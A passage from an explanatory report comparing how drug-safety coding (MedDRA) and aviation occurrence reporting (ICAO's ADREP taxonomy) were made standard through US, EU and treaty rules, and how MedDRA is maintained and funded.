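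The FDA and BIO also disagreed about costs. The FDA expected the rule as a whole to save the industry nearly $40 million a year from the fourth year on, partly through more efficient databases. BIO expected costs to rise because companies would run one database for the FDA and another for everyone else. It asked the agency to recalculate the costs and publish a new proposal. It also wanted 18 months to comply with the whole rule, but the FDA had offered a year for MedDRA coding and 180 days for everything else.

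BIO could not speak for every company, and its members included many small firms that might have welcomed a waiver. Still, the FDA's cost estimates suggest why MedDRA attracted less opposition than other parts of the proposal. The new reporting duties would have cost an estimated $106.6 million a year, about four times MedDRA's recurring cost, and reports of medication errors alone accounted for $68.0 million.

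### What became of the proposal

After receiving many critical comments, the FDA split the proposal in two. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010) finalized the half on trials of unapproved drugs. The requirement to use MedDRA was in the half on marketed drugs, which the agency promised to address in "a future rule".

The FDA does not seem to have issued that rule. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Asks for Input on Post-Market Drug Safety Reporting*, a summary of an FDA notice, companies still have to send periodic reports every quarter for three years after a drug's approval and once a year after that. The 2003 proposal would have replaced this schedule, so its continued use suggests that the agency never adopted the marketed-drug half of the proposal as a whole. However, the FDA could have dropped the new schedule and kept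 the coding duty.

The FDA did change the same parts of its regulations in 2014, through a separate, much narrower rule that it had proposed in 2009. The 2014 rule requires companies to submit postmarketing reports in an electronic format that the agency can "process, review, and archive". It lists the elements a report must contain and leaves the technical details to guidance, which the FDA said relied on ICH standards. The rule took effect in June 2015.

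The FDA received only seven submissions with comments on its 2009 proposal, and several supported it. Many companies had been sending electronic reports voluntarily since 2001, so the rule mostly affected those that had not yet switched. The narrow proposal met less resistance than the 2003 package, but the FDA still took nearly five years to issue the final rule.

The arrangement was still in place in January 2025. A notice that month in the Federal Register (2025) described rules that require an electronic format the FDA can process, with temporary waivers for good cause. It referred companies to April 2022 guidance for details of electronic submission.

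| | EU, Article 25 | US, 2003 proposal | US, 2014 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties with duties | States, companies and the EMA | Companies | Companies |
| Duty | Use MedDRA for safety information generally | Code reactions to marketed drugs with preferred terms | Send reports in a format the FDA can process |
| Version or standard | No version of MedDRA fixed | Latest version when the company learns of the case | Technical details left to guidance |
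| Exceptions | None in the article | Waivers for economic hardship | Temporary waivers of the electronic format |
| Status | In force, with changes from 2026 | Apparently never adopted | In force since 2015 |

### A database as a mandate

The American experience raises the question of whether a regulator needs to require a vocabulary by law or can simply build its database around one. The 1999 interviews suggest that a database does little to make companies adopt its vocabulary while reports arrive on paper, because the FDA could translate the companies' COSTART terms into MedDRA itself.

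Electronic reporting moves this work to the company. A report can go straight from a company's database into the FDA's without anyone at the agency retyping it, and ICH's standard for such messages has fields for MedDRA terms. A company that still codes in COSTART now has to translate each reaction into MedDRA before it sends the report, so it has little reason to keep using COSTART.

The 2014 rule added legal weight to this pressure. FDA guidance is not itself binding, but a company that ignores the technical specifications may produce a report that the agency's system can't process, and then it has not met its duty to report. A regulator can therefore give a vocabulary nearly the force of law without naming it in a regulation. The strength of this effect depends on the software, because a company can still leave the coding to the FDA if the system accepts free text in place of the MedDRA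 term.

Specifying the vocabulary in a technical specification lets the agency change it much faster than if it were in a regulation, and the agency doesn't have to defend its choice in the same proceeding as a dozen unrelated duties. But because changes can be made faster, companies may have less chance to object.

It also achieves less than Article 25. A database's vocabulary affects only what companies send to the database. It does not affect the headings a company uses in its own safety reviews, or require anyone to ask ICH for a missing term or check whether a coder chose the right one. The European law also puts duties on the authorities, whereas an agency that has only chosen a vocabulary for its database can switch to another later.

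### How much the legal duties explain

In the United States, the FDA proposed requiring MedDRA coding but apparently never did, and MedDRA became the standard anyway. This could suggest that a common list was convenient enough to be adopted without a mandate.

The test is imperfect, though, because many companies that report to the FDA also sell medicines in Europe and Japan, where they need MedDRA. Keeping a second vocabulary for the United States would have been expensive, as the estimate of $15.0 million a year for older lists shows. European and Japanese requirements could change how an American company coded its data even if no American rule did. The FDA's announcement in 2000 had a similar effect, because a company that expected a requirement within a few years had little reason to wait for it. A better test would look at American companies that sold nothing abroad and had not heard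 of the FDA's plans, but there were probably few of them.

Commercial convenience also mattered. Companies had complained about multiple vocabularies before ICH took up the subject, and some planned to convert their old data without being asked. But convenience was just as strong a motive before 1997, when it had produced private lists like Hoechst's. A company gains from a common vocabulary only if its regulators and partners use it too, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A binding rule can end the waiting, as can a firm announcement from a regulator that every company must report to.

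The expectation that MedDRA coding would become compulsory probably did more to spread it than the rules themselves. Large companies converted because they could see that all their main regulators were going to use MedDRA. Formal rules probably mattered more for companies with few products and few reports, which gained little from a worldwide list but still had to pay for training. The FDA was prepared to give these companies waivers.

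### Beyond the founding regions

Regulators outside the founding regions had less influence over MedDRA and, at first, less reason to use it. ICH's membership rules now give them a reason to. To join, a regulator must already apply a few basic guidelines, on matters such as the conduct of clinical trials. Once it joins, it gets a say in the vocabulary and is also obliged to use it, because members are expected to implement further guidelines, including M1, the one on MedDRA.

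A regulator can also adopt MedDRA without requiring the people who report to use it. Australia's regulator assigns the terms itself, much as the FDA could when reports came on paper. This suits a country where many reports come from doctors and patients, who have no reason to learn a coding system. However, the agency needs more coders as reports increase, whereas requiring companies to code leaves most of that work with them.

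MedDRA replaced two older side-effect vocabularies, COSTART and WHO-ART. COSTART was the FDA's own list, so the agency could abandon it by changing its database. WHO-ART was harder to drop because WHO's monitoring program received reports from many countries, and the change would affect the national centres that coded in it. But as Europe, Japan and the United States moved to MedDRA, a growing share of the reports reaching WHO would have needed translation back into the smaller WHO-ART list, losing detail. WHO's program eventually changed to MedDRA too.

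## Treaty and European rules that made ADREP the reporting standard

Drug regulators can make a company code its reports because the company needs their permission to sell. ICAO has no such power over airlines, manufacturers or pilots. Its rules bind states, which must then bind everyone else through their own laws. The treaty duty to report in ADREP terms reaches almost every country, but it covers fairly few events and many states neglect it. The European Union's rules covered far more events in fewer countries and got much better results.

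### How an ICAO standard binds

ICAO's annexes contain standards, which say what a state "shall" do, and recommended practices, which say what it "should" do. ICAO (2024) counts more than 12,000 of the two combined, for 193 member states. Standards are binding, but under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that can't or won't follow one may depart from it and must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. For example, a state could notify ICAO that it reports only accidents to heavy aircraft, and then lawfully leave out the light ones. A state doesn't have to notify ICAO under Article 38 if it ignores a recommended practice.

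States used this freedom from the beginning. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident Inquiry* (1966) includes a supplement from June 1952 that lists the differences from the first edition of Annex 13 that states had notified. Such lists show disagreement better than neglect, because a government that accepts a standard and then forgets to send its reports has no difference to notify.

A state that accepts the standard still has to assign someone to carry it out, or its investigators may have no instruction to report to ICAO. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, wrote the annex's reporting chapter into national rules and gave the duty to the country's accident investigation unit.

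ICAO audits its members and publishes the results. One audit question, which ICAO also uses as a training exercise, is whether the state has "developed and implemented procedures" for sending preliminary ADREP reports. ICAO supplies a fictional model for states to adapt, *Forwarding of Preliminary ADREP Reports*, which gives the investigator in charge two working days to check whether an accident meets the criteria. But a state that has had no recent accident can show an auditor little beyond its written procedure, so a good answer doesn't prove that reports will arrive.

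ICAO cannot fine a state that fails this audit question. A bad audit can embarrass a government and worry the foreign regulators who let its airlines land, but this is one question among hundreds, and late reports are unlikely to get a state's airlines grounded.

### What Annex 13 asks for

The state where an accident happens normally starts the reporting, and the state that conducts the investigation (usually the same one) continues it. Mistos (2024), in *Annex 13 Reporting Obligations*, goes through the duties paragraph by paragraph for ICAO's investigation section. The airline pilots' federation IFALPA summarizes the annex's current edition (July 2024) in *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026). The table shows what a state must send to ICAO.

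| Report to ICAO | Events covered | When due | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Accidents, serious incidents and incidents to be investigated, if the aircraft is over 2,250 kg or a turbojet | Promptly | Set items, mostly in free text |
| Preliminary report | Accidents to aircraft over 2,250 kg | Within 30 days | Contents not specified |
| Accident data report | Accidents to aircraft over 2,250 kg | As soon as practicable after the investigation | Compatible with the ADREP taxonomy |
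| Incident data report | Investigated incidents to aircraft over 5,700 kg | As soon as practicable after the investigation | Compatible with the ADREP taxonomy |
| Final report | Accidents and investigated incidents, aircraft over 5,700 kg | If possible within 12 months | Narrative, with a recommended layout |

Suppose an airliner registered and operated in Jordan, and designed and built in Brazil, slides off a runway in Kenya and breaks its landing gear. Kenya notifies Jordan, Brazil and ICAO, then sends all three a preliminary report within 30 days. When the investigation ends, Kenya sends ICAO the data report, in which the runway excursion and the gear failure appear as coded events. If Kenya finishes within the 30 days, it can skip the preliminary report and send the data report at once.

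Kenya would send ICAO no report if a four-seat Cessna of 1.1 tonnes had the same accident. It would send a preliminary report to the other states only if the accident raised a question about the aircraft's airworthiness or something else of interest to them. If the airliner had stopped on the grass undamaged, Kenya would have to send ICAO a data report only if it had decided to investigate.

The weight limits keep the number of reports manageable, but they are a crude guide to how many people are at risk. The Twin Otter, a small airliner with up to 19 seats, has a maximum weight of about 5,670 kg. An accident involving one requires a data report, but an incident doesn't, even if everyone aboard nearly died.

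### Where the annex requires coding

A state can complete most of the early steps without using the taxonomy. The notification has thirteen items, and only the first has a set list of answers (ACCID for an accident, INCID for a serious incident). The rest are facts such as the registration, the position and the number of people aboard, plus a description in the sender's own words, for which Mistos gives the example "aircraft collided with a mountainside". The annex doesn't describe any attributes for the preliminary report, and some states just resend their notification with updated details.

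Coding becomes compulsory with the data report. Mistos calls this report the data version of the final report, and IFALPA says it includes the occurrence class, flight phase, occurrence category and event types. SKYbrary's *Reporting metadata specification* (2025) lists the 28 fields that ICAO requires at minimum. Half take their answers from fixed lists, though several of those are only country or airport codes. ICAO enforces some of these requirements through its database, rejecting any notification that lacks the fields needed to identify the occurrence.

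The minimum goes only as far as the event type and leaves out the explanatory factors, the codes for causes on which Pouliquen's coders agreed least. A state can therefore meet it by coding what happened and describing the reasons in the narrative. This loses information but probably makes the required part of the data more reliable.

The final report, the document most people read after a crash, does not have to use codes. The annex only recommends a layout for it.

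ICAO also does not require states to use ADREP in their own incident databases. Annex 19, on safety management, requires each state to run a mandatory reporting system that includes incidents. ICAO only recommends a format for the database, and SKYbrary says states are "urged" to use the taxonomy in national reporting. States do not have to report most incidents to ICAO, so a state could comply fully with the standards and still keep nearly all its safety records in its own vocabulary.

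A state that does this can convert the few reports it must file into ADREP terms. ICAO offers a free online form for filing them, or a link that translates reports from the state's own system. A state may also run the European software, ECCAIRS, as its national database, so that its reports use ADREP terms from the start.

### The 2003 directive and why Europe replaced it

The European Union's 2003 directive on occurrence reporting required each member state to set up a mandatory reporting system and share what it collected. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020), states fitted the directive alongside their existing European and international reporting duties in different ways and ended up with multiple databases. The directive didn't apply to airlines, airports or maintenance firms as organizations, and it didn't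 require anyone to analyze the data.

In its 2012 proposal for a new law, which EUmonitor reproduces, the Commission called the integration of occurrence data "not harmonised" and "unstructured", and said this left the information incomplete and of limited use for safety. It also noted that people feared punishment by their employers or prosecution if they reported, and that protection varied between states.

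So a legal duty to collect and exchange reports had not made Europe's reports comparable. The Commission chose to regulate the databases instead of issuing more guidance and leaving the form of each database to its owner.

### What Regulation 376/2014 requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which took effect in November 2015, requires databases to use formats that are standardized and "compatible with the ECCAIRS software and the ADREP taxonomy". The requirement applies to organizations that operate, build, maintain or handle aircraft or provide other aviation services; to the national authorities that receive their reports; and to EASA. ICAO had only urged this on states, but the regulation made it law and applied it to private companies as well.

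Under the European rules, pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff and ground handlers must report significant occurrences within 72 hours of learning of them. They can do this in their own words, without knowing any codes. If a worker at a large airport backs a baggage loader into an airliner and dents a door, she tells her employer what happened. The employer then has 72 hours from learning of the dent to report it to the national authority. Both store the report in compatible databases, and the authority sends it to the European Central Repository, the Union's shared database, within 30 days of entering it. Under Annex 13, the dent might never have been reported outside the airport.

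EASA's *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* explains that the format rules apply to voluntary reports as well as mandatory ones. This is sensible, since an analyst counting one type of event, such as dented doors, needs to include both kinds of report.

The European aviation rules require only compatibility with ADREP, whereas companies must use MedDRA under the European medicines rules. An airline can keep "tail strike" in its own database if it converts the term when it sends the report. The occurrence categories group tail strikes with hard and off-center landings under abnormal runway contact, so the airline must also convert the more detailed event to preserve the difference. Companies with good systems therefore didn't have to replace them. Small organizations can use a database as simple as one data file with the mandatory fields.

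The regulation also goes further than the medicines rules by naming a piece of software, ECCAIRS. It doesn't specify a version, so the Commission could later replace ECCAIRS with a rebuilt system without changing the wording.

Several other provisions address the old directive's weaknesses. Organizations and authorities must check the stored report against the information they first collected, much as drug companies must monitor their MedDRA coding. The Commission and EASA must provide guidance, workshops and training for the staff who enter data. Nobody may use the reports to assign blame or liability, and the national databases and EASA's don't record names or addresses. These protections have limits, such as for gross negligence, but they matter because a taxonomy is of little use if workers don't report incidents.

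The United Kingdom kept the requirement for compatible formats in its own law after leaving the European Union.

### How well Europe complied

By the end of 2014, the European Central Repository held 1,125,264 reports, according to the European Commission's review. In 2019 it held 2,548,578, including 291,458 added that year. The 31 contributing states were the EU members, then including the United Kingdom, plus Norway, Iceland and Switzerland. The Commission found that every member state was updating the repository as the law required.

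More reports don't necessarily mean more complete reporting, because nobody knows how many minor incidents went unreported before or after 2015. The review also found that some organizations had been slow to build reporting systems and that some had no formal quality checks. Most states stored mandatory and voluntary reports together without marking which was which, so the Commission could not tell how well companies and staff were complying with mandatory reporting. The Commission was also evaluating its own law, which could have biased the review. Even so, reports from all 31 states in one repository are strong evidence that the duty to collect and transfer reports took effect in practice.

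Some states complained to the Commission that collecting and processing the reports left them little time for analysis. This is a real drawback of the European approach, because someone has to process every extra event the law covers, and even well-coded reports can't help prevent accidents unless someone studies them.

Unlike ICAO, the Commission can also open infringement cases against member states, which can end in the Union's court. It did so against 11 states after finding that they had failed to name a body responsible for the rules that protect reporters. These cases show states that the Commission is prepared to enforce this regulation, although they were not about coding.

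### How well states report to ICAO

The ADREP database held a little over 42,000 records in May 2024, going back to 1970. Europe's repository took in about seven times as many in 2019 alone. Most of that gap comes from scope, since ICAO collects reports of accidents and serious incidents to larger aircraft, while Europe also collects reports of minor events such as a dented door. ICAO's own papers also show that states never send much of what they are required to report.

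In March 2020 the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's technical body, discussed concerns about a "low level of reporting" to ADREP by states, according to ICAO's *Progress Report on the Accident/Incident Data Reporting (ADREP) System* (2021). ICAO was partly at fault because it lacked the staff to enter all the reports that states sent. By May 2021 it had added more than 200 missing entries, using the states' information and its own. It had also written to states three times asking them to lend people to maintain the database, but no state had offered anyone.

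Reporting was worse in Asia and the Pacific. ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and Doc 9756 Amendments, ADREP Data Reporting* (2021) told the region's investigators that direct input from states on incidents and serious incidents was "very rare". Most of the data came from manufacturers, international organizations, safety associations, the press and social media.

None of these papers gives the share of reportable accidents that states themselves report. The closest figures are for final reports, which are a separate duty. According to FlightGlobal, IATA, the airlines' trade association, found a public final report for only 57 percent of cases from 2018 to 2023. The Safety Critical Systems Club quotes IATA as saying that 63 percent of accident investigations from 2019 to 2023 met Annex 13's requirements. Earlier, an ICAO working group looked for the final reports on 1,157 fatal accidents from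 1990 to 2016. ICAO's *Why Final Reports are not publicly available* records that, for each of 116 investigation authorities, the group could not find the report on at least one accident.

These figures are only a rough guide to ADREP reporting, because a state could send ICAO its coded data without publishing the final report, or publish the report without sending the data. But the final report is the main source for the data report, and a state can hardly have coded the findings of an investigation it hasn't finished. ICAO probably doesn't receive complete data reports on many more than two thirds of the accidents it should hear about, and the share may be much lower. Reporting may be improving, at least for final reports, according to FlightGlobal's *ICAO indicates improving trend in timeliness and availability of investigation reports*.

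### The group that fills the gaps

ICAO relies on both states and the Occurrence Validation Study Group for its accident statistics. The group reviews the previous year's reports and turns them into an agreed list. ICAO (2023) traces the group to the 1999 world meeting of investigators, which recommended that experts develop safety indicators and analyze accident data. The experts soon decided that no single set of indicators would suit everyone, and that a clean list of accidents would be more useful.

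The group does a preliminary review by teleconference in the middle of the year and completes the list the following February. Information from states is often "preliminary, missing or incomplete", so members fill in and correct what they can. They add accidents and serious incidents that no state reported, and ICAO has four weeks to verify these with the state where each one happened. They also recode accidents whose category was "unknown" once an investigation shows which category applies.

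In 2021 the group had about 17 members from national and regional bodies, including the American and European aviation authorities, about 8 from international organizations, and about 8 from manufacturers. ICAO's headquarters and regional offices supplied about 11 more. The manufacturers include Boeing and Airbus, which therefore help classify accidents involving their own aircraft, although ICAO describes the industry members as technical advisers.

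Their corrections matter because there are so few accidents. According to ICAO's regional safety report for Europe, five high-risk categories, such as runway excursion and mid-air collision, made up 8 percent of the accident categories for larger scheduled aircraft in 2025, up from 4.55 percent in 2024. Those percentages are consistent with two cases out of 25 in 2025 and one out of 22 in 2024, in which case a single miscoded accident could have produced the whole increase. ICAO also uses the validated list to choose the high-risk categories and to decide where to direct its audits.

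The Asia-Pacific office assured states that the group would very rarely miss an incident, however minor. This is believable for an airliner running off a runway, which passengers can see and record on their phones, but less so for a faulty warning that only the two pilots noticed. The group also reviews only airplanes over 5,700 kg, so it does not check whether states have reported accidents to smaller ones such as the Twin Otter, even though they have the same duty to do so.

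The group has nonetheless done much to make ADREP the world's standard. Even if a state sends a half-empty form or nothing at all, the accident enters the official list in ADREP terms because the group codes it. The FDA likewise made up for reporters who did not use the standard vocabulary when reports came on paper. In both cases, the statistics were more uniform than the reporting behind them.

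### Why near-universal membership was not enough

Very few countries report to ICAO, even though nearly all are members. Weak sanctions are part of the reason, but probably not the largest part, because reporting takes little money or effort and few governments have a motive to refuse.

Lack of practice seems at least as important. Airlines flew almost 39 million flights in 2025 and had roughly one accident for every 760,000, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club. That is about 50 accidents for 193 states, so many investigation authorities will go years without one. The International Federation of Airworthiness published a speech in 2026 suggesting that many states had lost the ability to investigate accidents because they had so few. Coding skills must fade in the same way. A drug company's coder chooses MedDRA terms all day, while an investigator in a small country may need ADREP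 once in five years and have to relearn it each time.

Doubt about definitions also delays reporting. The Asia-Pacific office thought that direct reports were rare because states took so long to decide whether an incident was serious. Annex 13's 2020 edition added a flow chart to help them decide. The office proposed a simpler way to report, in which states would fill in and email a spreadsheet with 17 columns and the category definitions on a second sheet. To reassure governments, it suggested that only the validation group should see the data, and that ICAO should remove identifying details as necessary before using the data in reports.

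ICAO sells a $15,600 package for authorities that want to set up ADREP reporting. It includes 20 days of remote help from an expert, a three-day online workshop for 12 people, and forms for the notification and the preliminary report. ICAO lists the form for the data report, the one in which coding is compulsory, as included "when it becomes available".

European authorities had several advantages over these states. Their staff got practice by handling occurrence reports every day, and the law required the Commission and EASA to train them. Most of these authorities were also richer and might have reported well under a weaker rule. But many of the same countries had produced incompatible data under the 2003 directive, so wealth alone probably doesn't explain the improvement.

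## Who maintains the two vocabularies and who pays

Laws and treaties can require people to use a vocabulary, but someone still has to keep it up to date. MedDRA has a permanent contractor that handles more than a thousand proposed changes every six months, and drug companies' subscriptions pay for the work. ICAO's accident investigation office maintains the ADREP taxonomy with help from outside experts, and has no comparable income. MedDRA's arrangement helped in April 2020, when the contractor added terms for COVID-19 within weeks. But even a well-maintained vocabulary can't guarantee that two coders will choose the same term.

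### How a new term gets into MedDRA

In 2022 the contractor, MSSO, added the term "COVID-19 rebound" to MedDRA version 25.1, for an infection that returns after the patient seemed to be recovering. Users had asked for the COVID-19 terms added in that version, according to ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022). Suppose one of those users was a drug company whose coder had received a doctor's report containing the word "rebound" and found no matching term in the list.

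The company would submit a change request through WebCR, an online tool that lets MedDRA users propose new terms, changes to existing terms and corrections to translations. MSSO's medical officers, including an international panel, then review the request. According to O'Hare and colleagues, the reviewers check that the proposal is medically accurate and complete, follows MedDRA's conventions and fits internationally accepted medical standards.

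The reviewers also had to decide whether COVID-19 rebound was a separate medical concept. They made it a lowest level term under the existing preferred term COVID-19. The coder can keep the doctor's word, but an analyst who counts preferred terms will count rebounds together with all other cases of the disease. If the reviewers had made it a preferred term, it would have had its own line in many safety tables, and analysts would have been more likely to notice it.

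MSSO approves most requests. For version 25.1, released in September 2022, it approved 871 of 1,083, refused 210 and put off two. For version 29.0, released in March 2026, it approved 1,042 of 1,380, according to RegIntelHub, a newsletter for drug-safety staff. As a result, the list keeps growing. It gained 1,571 preferred terms, about 6 percent, between September 2022 and September 2025.

ICH explains every decision on a version, including refusals, in a report that comes with the English download. Users can also look up in WebCR every request that MSSO has considered since version 5.1. A coder who thinks a term is missing can check whether someone has already requested it and, if MSSO refused it, why.

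Users can also suggest broader improvements, such as removing an inconsistency across many terms. ICH calls these proactivity requests. None were open while MSSO was preparing version 25.1, which suggests that users mostly ask for a term when they need it for a particular report. Someone else therefore has to maintain the list as a whole, and MSSO submits its own change requests to do this.

The approved term first appears in a weekly update file, and users can see it in MedDRA's online browser. It becomes official with the next release. English versions come out on 1 March and 1 September, and the translations follow two weeks later. If a term is approved early in the cycle, coders may have to use the nearest existing one for months.

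### Changing versions on the same day

The changeover continues after a new version is released. If, on 2 September 2022, a company had sent a report coded "COVID-19 rebound" to a regulator whose database still held version 25.0, the database would not have recognized the code. The Danish Medicines Agency therefore advises switching on a coordinated date.

Users get about two months to prepare. Version 19.0, for example, was due to take effect on 2 May 2016, according to the blog ePharmacovigilance. Software suppliers need part of that time. According to Veeva's *Safety Central Dictionary Updates*, the date for version 28.1 to reach users of its drug-safety software was 6 October 2025, and the date for version 29.0 was 1 April 2026. Both dates are about a month after the release.

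The amount of work depends on the type of version. Version 25.1 was a "simple change" version, in which MSSO altered only preferred terms and lowest level terms. In a "complex change" version such as 29.0, MSSO can also alter the groups above them, so a company has to check its saved searches and the tables built on those groups.

Even a simple version can change how many old reports are counted under a term. MSSO sometimes demotes a preferred term, which makes it a lowest level term under another preferred term. If a company has 40 reports under the demoted term, all 40 are counted under the other preferred term after the switch, even though nobody has edited them, and they may look like a sudden rise. MSSO offers subscribers a free tool that compares any two versions, so an analyst who knows about it can tell whether the rise comes from the new version or from what happened to patients.

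MSSO also keeps terms it no longer considers current, so nobody had to recode a database just because a term had gone out of use. It presumably does this because deleting them would leave old reports with codes that no longer exist. Version 25.1 had 9,304 of these terms, or 11 percent of all terms at the lowest level.

Clinical trials need a slower timetable because a trial may outlast several versions of MedDRA. The FDA requires MedDRA for adverse events in the trial data that companies submit electronically with applications. It announces the transition date for version updates in the Federal Register, and the date is always 15 March (FDA, 2017). Companies therefore know well ahead when they will need a newer version for a submission.

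### Who decides what

ICH owns MedDRA, a committee of ICH members sets its direction, and MSSO does the daily work. Mozzicato (2009), in *MedDRA*, describes MSSO as an independent organization. Japan has a counterpart, the Japanese Maintenance Organization, according to LIMSWiki, an online encyclopedia for laboratories.

The committee has changed its name more than once, which makes older documents confusing. It was the MedDRA Management Board in 2009, later the MedDRA Management Committee, and by May 2025 the MedDRA Steering Committee, the name used in the Swiss drug regulator's report *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (Swissmedic, 2025). In 2009 the board reported to ICH's own Steering Committee, which was a different body.

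In 2021 its members were the regulators and industry associations of ICH, plus the British and Canadian regulators, with WHO as an observer, according to Sharma. The British agency, which had supplied the first draft more than twenty years earlier, still had its own seat.

The committee decides matters that affect everyone who uses the list, and doesn't need to discuss whether rebound deserves a term. In 2020, for example, it approved translations into up to 17 more European languages to support electronic product information, and in 2021 it approved an Arabic translation. By mid-2026, MedDRA was available in 27 languages, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*.

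It also decides on changes to the top of the hierarchy. MedDRA had 26 system organ classes from the beginning until version 19.0, when the board endorsed a class for product issues, such as manufacturing faults, supply problems and counterfeit medicines. MSSO put 14 new preferred terms into the class and moved others there, mainly from a class for general disorders, where they fit awkwardly because product issues are not disorders. The old arrangement lasted 17 years, whereas users could get an ordinary new term in about half a year.

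To extend the list into a new subject, MSSO must consult the committee, and relevant experts must help develop the concepts (MedDRA MSSO). The individual terms then go through the usual change requests. These requirements protect companies and regulators from a contractor that might otherwise add whole subjects to create more work for itself.

ICH chose MSSO by tender and would keep the terminology if it changed contractors, so it could replace MSSO for poor work. But a change would be risky, because MSSO's medical officers know the conventions and thousands of past decisions, and a new contractor would have to learn them with the next version already due.

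### Why companies pay and regulators don't

MedDRA is free for all regulators worldwide and for academics, healthcare providers and non-profit organizations. Companies pay on a sliding scale based on annual revenue. Developers who build MedDRA into software have a separate type of subscription.

The FDA's 2003 estimate for subscriptions works out to about $22,000 a year for each firm that the proposed rule would have affected, if all of them had subscribed. A particular company's bill may differ greatly from this average, because start-ups and multinationals pay very different rates. ICH has also reduced its rates since the estimate was made.

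It did so for 2017 and again for 2018. *Updated* (Mezher, 2017), a news article for regulatory professionals, reports ICH's explanation that it could now spread the costs of maintaining MedDRA "over a wider base", with more than 5,000 subscribing organizations. Most of MSSO's work costs the same however many people use the result. Its medical officers review a request for the term "COVID-19 rebound" once, whether ten companies need it or a thousand.

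There are good reasons not to charge regulators. Companies need MedDRA mainly because their regulators use it, so each new authority that adopts it gives more companies a reason to subscribe. A fee might have led an authority with a small budget to stay with WHO-ART, and the companies reporting to it would then have had to use both vocabularies. In 2017 WHO's monitoring centre in Uppsala was helping countries move from WHO-ART to MedDRA, which would have been harder if those countries had to pay.

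Charging by revenue rather than by use also avoids rewarding companies for coding fewer reports. A company pays the same fee whether it reports ten side effects or ten thousand. The same reasoning would apply to any similar fee on AI developers. Charging by revenue benefits small companies as well, though they still have to train their coders.

A contractor that depended on the goodwill of a few large drug companies might be slow to add a term they didn't want. ICH's arrangement reduces this risk because the fees come from thousands of subscribers, regulators sit on the committee that oversees MSSO, and anyone with access to WebCR can read the reasons for a refusal. But the industry also has seats on the committee, so the protection depends on regulators taking an active interest in tedious work.

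Another drawback is that a paid list can't circulate freely. MSSO has an online service for checking whether business partners subscribe, presumably because a company may not share the terminology with one that doesn't. A free list would avoid such checks, but somebody else would have to pay the medical officers.

### The COVID-19 terms of April 2020

Version 23.0 of MedDRA came out on 1 March 2020 with no term for COVID-19. WHO had already declared the disease a global emergency, and doctors were treating it with medicines approved for other illnesses. When a patient reacted badly, the coder had to record both the reaction and the reason for the treatment, but MedDRA had no exact term for the reason.

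ICH first planned to follow the normal timetable. On 1 April it announced that new terms were visible in the online browser but would become official only with version 23.1 in September (Mezher, 2020). Until then, coders were to use the more general terms. For the first six months of the pandemic, a test for the virus would have been coded as a "viral test", the same as a test for any other virus.

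ICH changed its mind within days. O'Hare and colleagues date the special update to 10 April and the release itself to 19 April. It contained 68 new terms. MSSO explained them in two webinars, on 17 and 20 April, which reached more than 1,100 people. UMC, the Uppsala centre, installed the updated version and issued advice on coding, according to UMC's *How to capture ICSRs for COVID-19 treatments*. ("ICSR" is the industry's abbreviation for a case report.)

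This was possible because MSSO already had the medical reviewers and the tools to produce a release, and because the committee could approve an exception without asking every ICH member to negotiate it. Users also knew where to get new files and how to install them. ICH could not have managed an April release if it had first needed to recruit experts and find money.

The existing structure also made the work much easier, because MSSO could place the 68 terms within it instead of designing a scheme for a new kind of illness. Most terms for tests went into the class for investigations, terms for treatment went into the class for medical procedures, and terms for exposure went into the class for injuries. For the infection itself, MSSO added a new high level term, Coronavirus infections, inside an existing class.

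The April list was also far from complete, as the later releases show.

| Version | Release | New COVID-19 terms |
|---|---|---|
| 23.0 | March 2020 | 0 |
| 23.0, updated | April 2020 | 68 |
| 23.1 | September 2020 | 61 |
| 24.0 | March 2021 | 26 |
| 24.1 | September 2021 | 19 |
| 25.0 | March 2022 | More than 50 |
| 25.1 | September 2022 | 11 |
| 26.0 | March 2023 | 8 |

More than two thirds of the terms came after the emergency release. Nobody could have written all of them in April 2020, because there were no vaccines and doctors had not yet described long-lasting illness after the infection. MSSO could publish the most urgent terms first because it knew it could add more in September.

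O'Hare and colleagues say the hardest part of the quick release was deciding which steps of a six-month cycle could fit into a few days without weakening the quality checks. Some national authorities were also slow to adopt the terms, because they had their own approval procedures and were not equally ready, so for a while two countries could record the same reaction in different words. The updated list kept the version number 23.0, so an analyst could not tell from that number alone which of the two lists the coder had used.

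These authors are judging their own employer, so their statement that users received the update well is harder to trust than the dates and the number of terms. Swissmedic's *Virtual meetings instead of ICH meetings in Vancouver during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) also mentions about 70 new terms. MSSO has since written procedures for similar emergencies, so the next release of this kind should depend less on improvisation.

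### Whether coders choose the same terms

MSSO maintains the list under a certified quality system (ISO 9001), which does not cover the coding done by companies, hospitals and agencies. Maintenance can make consistent coding possible by supplying clear terms, but more terms also give coders more ways to differ. For a patient whose fever came back, one coder may enter "COVID-19 rebound" and another "COVID-19". This difference does little harm, since both entries count as the same preferred term.

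The two pharmacy research assistants agreed most often when they used MedDRA, which is encouraging because a list of its size could easily have produced less agreement than smaller ones. But the test used only one pair of coders, and both had the same kind of job, so it is weak evidence about how often coders in Tokyo and New Jersey, trained by different employers, would agree on the same report.

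ICH tries to make coding more consistent through written guidance. One of its working groups issues two documents, one on choosing terms and one on retrieving data, and revises both with every release of the dictionary. The full versions are available in six languages, and condensed versions in the dictionary's other languages. Since 2017 the group has also maintained a companion document with more detailed examples on difficult subjects such as medication errors. In these cases the right term depends on what happened as well as on what the patient felt, so a dictionary alone isn't much help.

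Training is free for users, and more than 3,000 people took part in 2017, online and in classrooms from Brazil to China. During the pandemic, MSSO moved all training online and added exercises in which participants chose terms and compared answers. Attendance shows that users want help, but not whether they coded more consistently with one another afterwards.

Companies can also let software, called an autoencoder, make the first match between a reporter's words and dictionary terms. OEC Solution's *Medical Coding Dictionary Management & Maintenance* lists autoencoders among the things that can affect how reported words become dictionary terms. An autoencoder gives the same words the same term every time, which a tired coder may not, but it also repeats a wrong match in every report that uses those words.

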